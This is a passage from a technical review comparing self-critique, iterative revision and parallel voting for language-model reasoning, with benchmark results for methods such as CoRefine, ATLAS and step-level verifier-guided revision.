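Bilal and colleagues measured their largest gain against a low baseline. Their vote over eight answers from Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 29.4% on MATH-500, and refinement raised the score to 58.0%. Mirzaei's vote scored 58.0% without refinement on 150 of the same problems, using the instruction-tuned version of the model. If Bilal and colleagues used the base version, the extra calls may mainly have helped it finish its solutions and state its answers properly.

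However, voting would not necessarily win at equal compute, because extra votes soon stop helping. Mirzaei's 7B model scored 67.9% on MATH-500 with one sampled answer and 74.4% with 16. Bilal and colleagues grouped solutions to AIME 2024 problems by similarity and found an average of about 1.2 groups among two samples and only 2.5 among 32. Once extra votes stop helping, further compute may be better used for revision, even if each revision needs a lot of it.

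The results may conflict partly because the systems combine answers differently. Self-Refine returns its last revision, even if that revision made the answer worse. Bilal and colleagues vote over eight revised solutions, so the final answer can be right even if some revisions go wrong. At some depths and for some of their models, individual corrections did more harm than good, yet the final vote improved. Sharma and Chopra also combined the answers from all their steps, mostly by giving more weight to those the model was more confident about. But voting did not help the sequential answers in the experiments of Gu and colleagues, so how answers are combined can explain only part of the conflict.

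Most of Bilal and colleagues' gain remained when they removed the critique. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on MATH-500, rewriting without a critique accounts for 26.2 of the 28.6 points gained. Sharma and Chopra's sequential method has no separate critic. These successes are therefore better evidence for letting a model keep working than for written criticism.

The benefit of continuing may depend on what the history contains. The Qwen3 models in *The Sequential Edge*, which gained the most from continuing, were versions that don't think at length before answering. The models in Gu and colleagues' study had already thought until they stopped on their own. A model can build on an unfinished solution, but it may just copy a finished wrong one. Neither study tested this explanation, but it fits both, including Gu and colleagues' finding that showing only the latest solution worked slightly better than showing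 them all.

Results are mixed even with a stronger model. *ATLAS* tested several methods with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On GPQA, a vote over eight answers scored 83.3%, the same as a single answer, while a version of Self-Refine that had to keep revising scored 85.4%. On BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles, the vote scored 23.2% and that version of Self-Refine scored 21.1%. The gaps are four questions out of 198 and eight out of 388, and the methods did not have equal token budgets.

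The answers in all these tasks are either short enough for software to compare or programs that it can run. Essays and designs have no most common answer, so choosing among several drafts requires a judge. Mirzaei accepts that self-criticism may do better on such tasks, since it would no longer have to outperform voting. The judge can share the critic's flaws, so a fair test would need quality ratings from a source independent of both methods.

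### Letting the system decide when to continue

With a fixed number of rounds, an easy question uses as much compute as a hard one. Jin and colleagues' method, CoRefine, adds a small neural network (about 211,000 parameters) that determines after every attempt whether to continue. Its only input is the model's confidence in each token, averaged over 16 sections of the reasoning trace, so it has no access to the solution's text.

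The network chooses one of three actions:

- **Halt.** The system returns the current answer.
- **Rethink.** The solver sees the end of its previous reasoning and instructions to look for weak points and errors.
- **Alternative.** The solver receives instructions to try a completely different method.

Jin and colleagues trained the network on attempts with known outcomes. They used correct attempts as examples of when to halt, and labeled wrong ones according to which kind of retry later succeeded, or by a rule of thumb if there had been no retry. The network has to learn more than that high confidence means a correct answer, because in Qwen3 32B's traces the wrong attempts began with more confidence than the right ones and ended with less.

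CoRefine needed about 2.7 attempts per problem on average. Its headline saving of 190 times is relative to a vote over 512 answers, which is a wasteful baseline, since DeepSeek-8B was less accurate with 512 answers than with 20 on three of the four mathematics competitions. Compared with a vote over 20 answers, CoRefine generated 32% to 95% fewer tokens across three models and the four competitions, and its accuracy ranged from 4.6 points lower to 8.7 points higher. The main results do not include a vote over three answers, which would be the closest match in number of attempts.

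CoRefine was faster than the vote in six of the eight cases with published times, but on AIME 2024 with Qwen3 32B it took 38% longer despite using 95% fewer tokens. A branching version starts with four parallel attempts, expands those the network rejects and votes over those it accepts. This version was 16% to 63% faster than 20 votes in all eight cases, and its accuracy was at most 0.1 points lower.

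The branching version's decisions to stop were fairly reliable with DeepSeek-8B. On 94 of the 120 test problems, at least half of its decisions were to stop, and 87 of those 94 final answers were right (92.6%). On the hardest competition, 80% of such answers were right. The network's training data came from 30% of the 120 problems, so accuracy might be lower on new ones.

#### ATLAS: more attempts without revision

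In *ATLAS*, a language model called the orchestrator decides when to stop. It can request another solution or write the final answer. Each new solver receives only the original question, so it can't copy an earlier mistake. The orchestrator reads all the solutions and compares their reasoning. It is instructed to treat one solution as insufficient evidence and to give agreement between solutions more weight when their methods differ.

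The table compares this method with one that always draws eight solutions and then asks the same model to combine them. Both use Claude Sonnet 4.6. HLE-Verified is a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam.

| Test | ATLAS, accuracy | ATLAS, cost per question | Always eight, accuracy | Always eight, cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Verified | 56.0% | $1.59 | 58.0% | $3.71 |
| LiveCodeBench | 82.3% | $0.53 | 81.1% | $1.51 |
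| BabyVision | 23.7% | $0.27 | 23.2% | $0.56 |
| GPQA | 85.9% | $0.35 | 77.2% | $0.97 |

ATLAS cut the cost by 52% to 65%. On GPQA, it stopped after an average of 2.1 solutions. The other method scored 77.2% on GPQA, below the 83.3% the model scored with a single answer, so reading more solutions can make a model's final choice worse.

Besides the Self-Refine critic that often accepted the first draft, *ATLAS* tests a sceptical critic instructed not to accept anything before the third draft. Accuracy rose from 53% to 58% on HLE-Verified and from 82.8% to 85.4% on GPQA. The HLE-Verified score was two points above that of ATLAS, though the sample had only 100 questions. The new prompt both made the critic more sceptical and changed the number of rounds, so either could explain the gain.

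Reflexion also stopped too early in Mirzaei's experiments. The 1.5B model labelled its first answer correct on every question, so Reflexion never made a second attempt. Its score looked good for the compute it used because it was the score of a single answer. Evaluations of loops with a stopping rule should therefore report how often the loop continued.

In another variant of ATLAS, the orchestrator can give a new solver an instruction, such as to examine a point on which earlier solutions disagree. This raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 82.3% to 89.1% and on HLE-Verified from 56% to 60%, at slightly lower cost. The new solver receives something like a critic's comment but not the failed draft, which may be why it avoids the repetition that Gu and colleagues observed.

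### Revising one step or the whole solution

If the third of ten steps is wrong, a loop that critiques only complete solutions generates seven more steps based on the mistake and then rewrites everything. Checking each step as the solver writes it avoids that waste, but it requires many more checks and gives the critic more chances to flag a correct step as wrong.

Chang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Step-level Verifier-guided Hybrid Test-Time Scaling for Large Language Models*, used a separately trained model to score each step from 0 to 1. The solver criticises and rewrites a step only if its score is below 0.9, and the system keeps the new version only if it scores higher. Revision stops after five rounds, or earlier if the score passes 0.9 or rises by less than 0.2 over two rounds.

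The gains depended on the rule for keeping a revision. When Qwen2.5 7B replaced every step with its rewrite regardless of the score, accuracy on MATH-500 fell below that of the unrevised solutions. With the rule, accuracy rose until about the fifth round. Revising steps also worked better than revising whole solutions for all four models in this preliminary test, which used the same scoring model for both methods.

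The researchers then added step revision to a search that samples several candidates for each step. The table gives accuracy after a majority vote over 16 search paths.

| Model and test | Search without revision | Search with whole-solution revision | Search with step revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, GPQA | 36.9% | 33.3% | 39.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 69.6% | 60.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 23.3% | 30.0% |

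Step revision did best in each row, but its lead over a search without revision was only 1.8 to 3.0 points on the two larger tests. On AIME, the lead was three problems out of 30. When the scoring model chose the final answer, rather than a vote, the lead on GPQA disappeared. Chang and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Step revision used extra compute that the search without revision could have spent on more candidates.

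The method depends heavily on its scoring model. Qwen2.5 7B alone solved 75.2% of MATH-500. The full method raised this to 85.6% with the better scoring model and to only 77.6% with a weaker one.

### When a checker knows the answer

An informed critic makes revision more effective, but its information can help parallel sampling just as much, so a fair comparison must give both methods that information. A checker that is always right can pick the one correct answer out of eight, even if the other seven agree on a wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one program per problem, and 77.8% when Gu and colleagues used the hidden tests to choose among eight independent programs.

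Suppose a fresh attempt at a particular question succeeds with probability p, and a round of feedback and revision repairs a wrong answer with probability r. If both cost the same and a perfect checker stops either method at the first right answer, revision is the better next move only when r is greater than p. If the round costs as much as c fresh attempts, the condition becomes

r > 1 − (1 − p)ᶜ

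If a new attempt has a 10% chance of success and a critique round uses as much compute as two attempts, the round must have more than a 19% chance of correcting a wrong answer to be the better use of compute. Both probabilities should be measured on questions the solver has not yet solved, because its overall accuracy overstates its chance on those.

Revision did not pass this kind of test in Gu and colleagues' experiments. When a perfect checker chose the best answer from each method, parallel sampling kept or widened its lead. One would expect this if parallel answers are more varied, since a perfect checker needs only one of them to be right. Parallel sampling also stayed ahead when the solver was sent the errors from the public tests.

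Exact feedback can reverse the result when an answer is easy to adjust but hard to get right on the first try. In the exact-length writing tasks described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always succeeded within eight revisions. Nine independent drafts checked by the same program would have succeeded on at most about 38% of tasks, given the model's first-draft success rate. The program also took almost no compute to produce its feedback. Qwen3 1.7B, by contrast, gained so little from its revisions that nine fresh drafts might have done as well.
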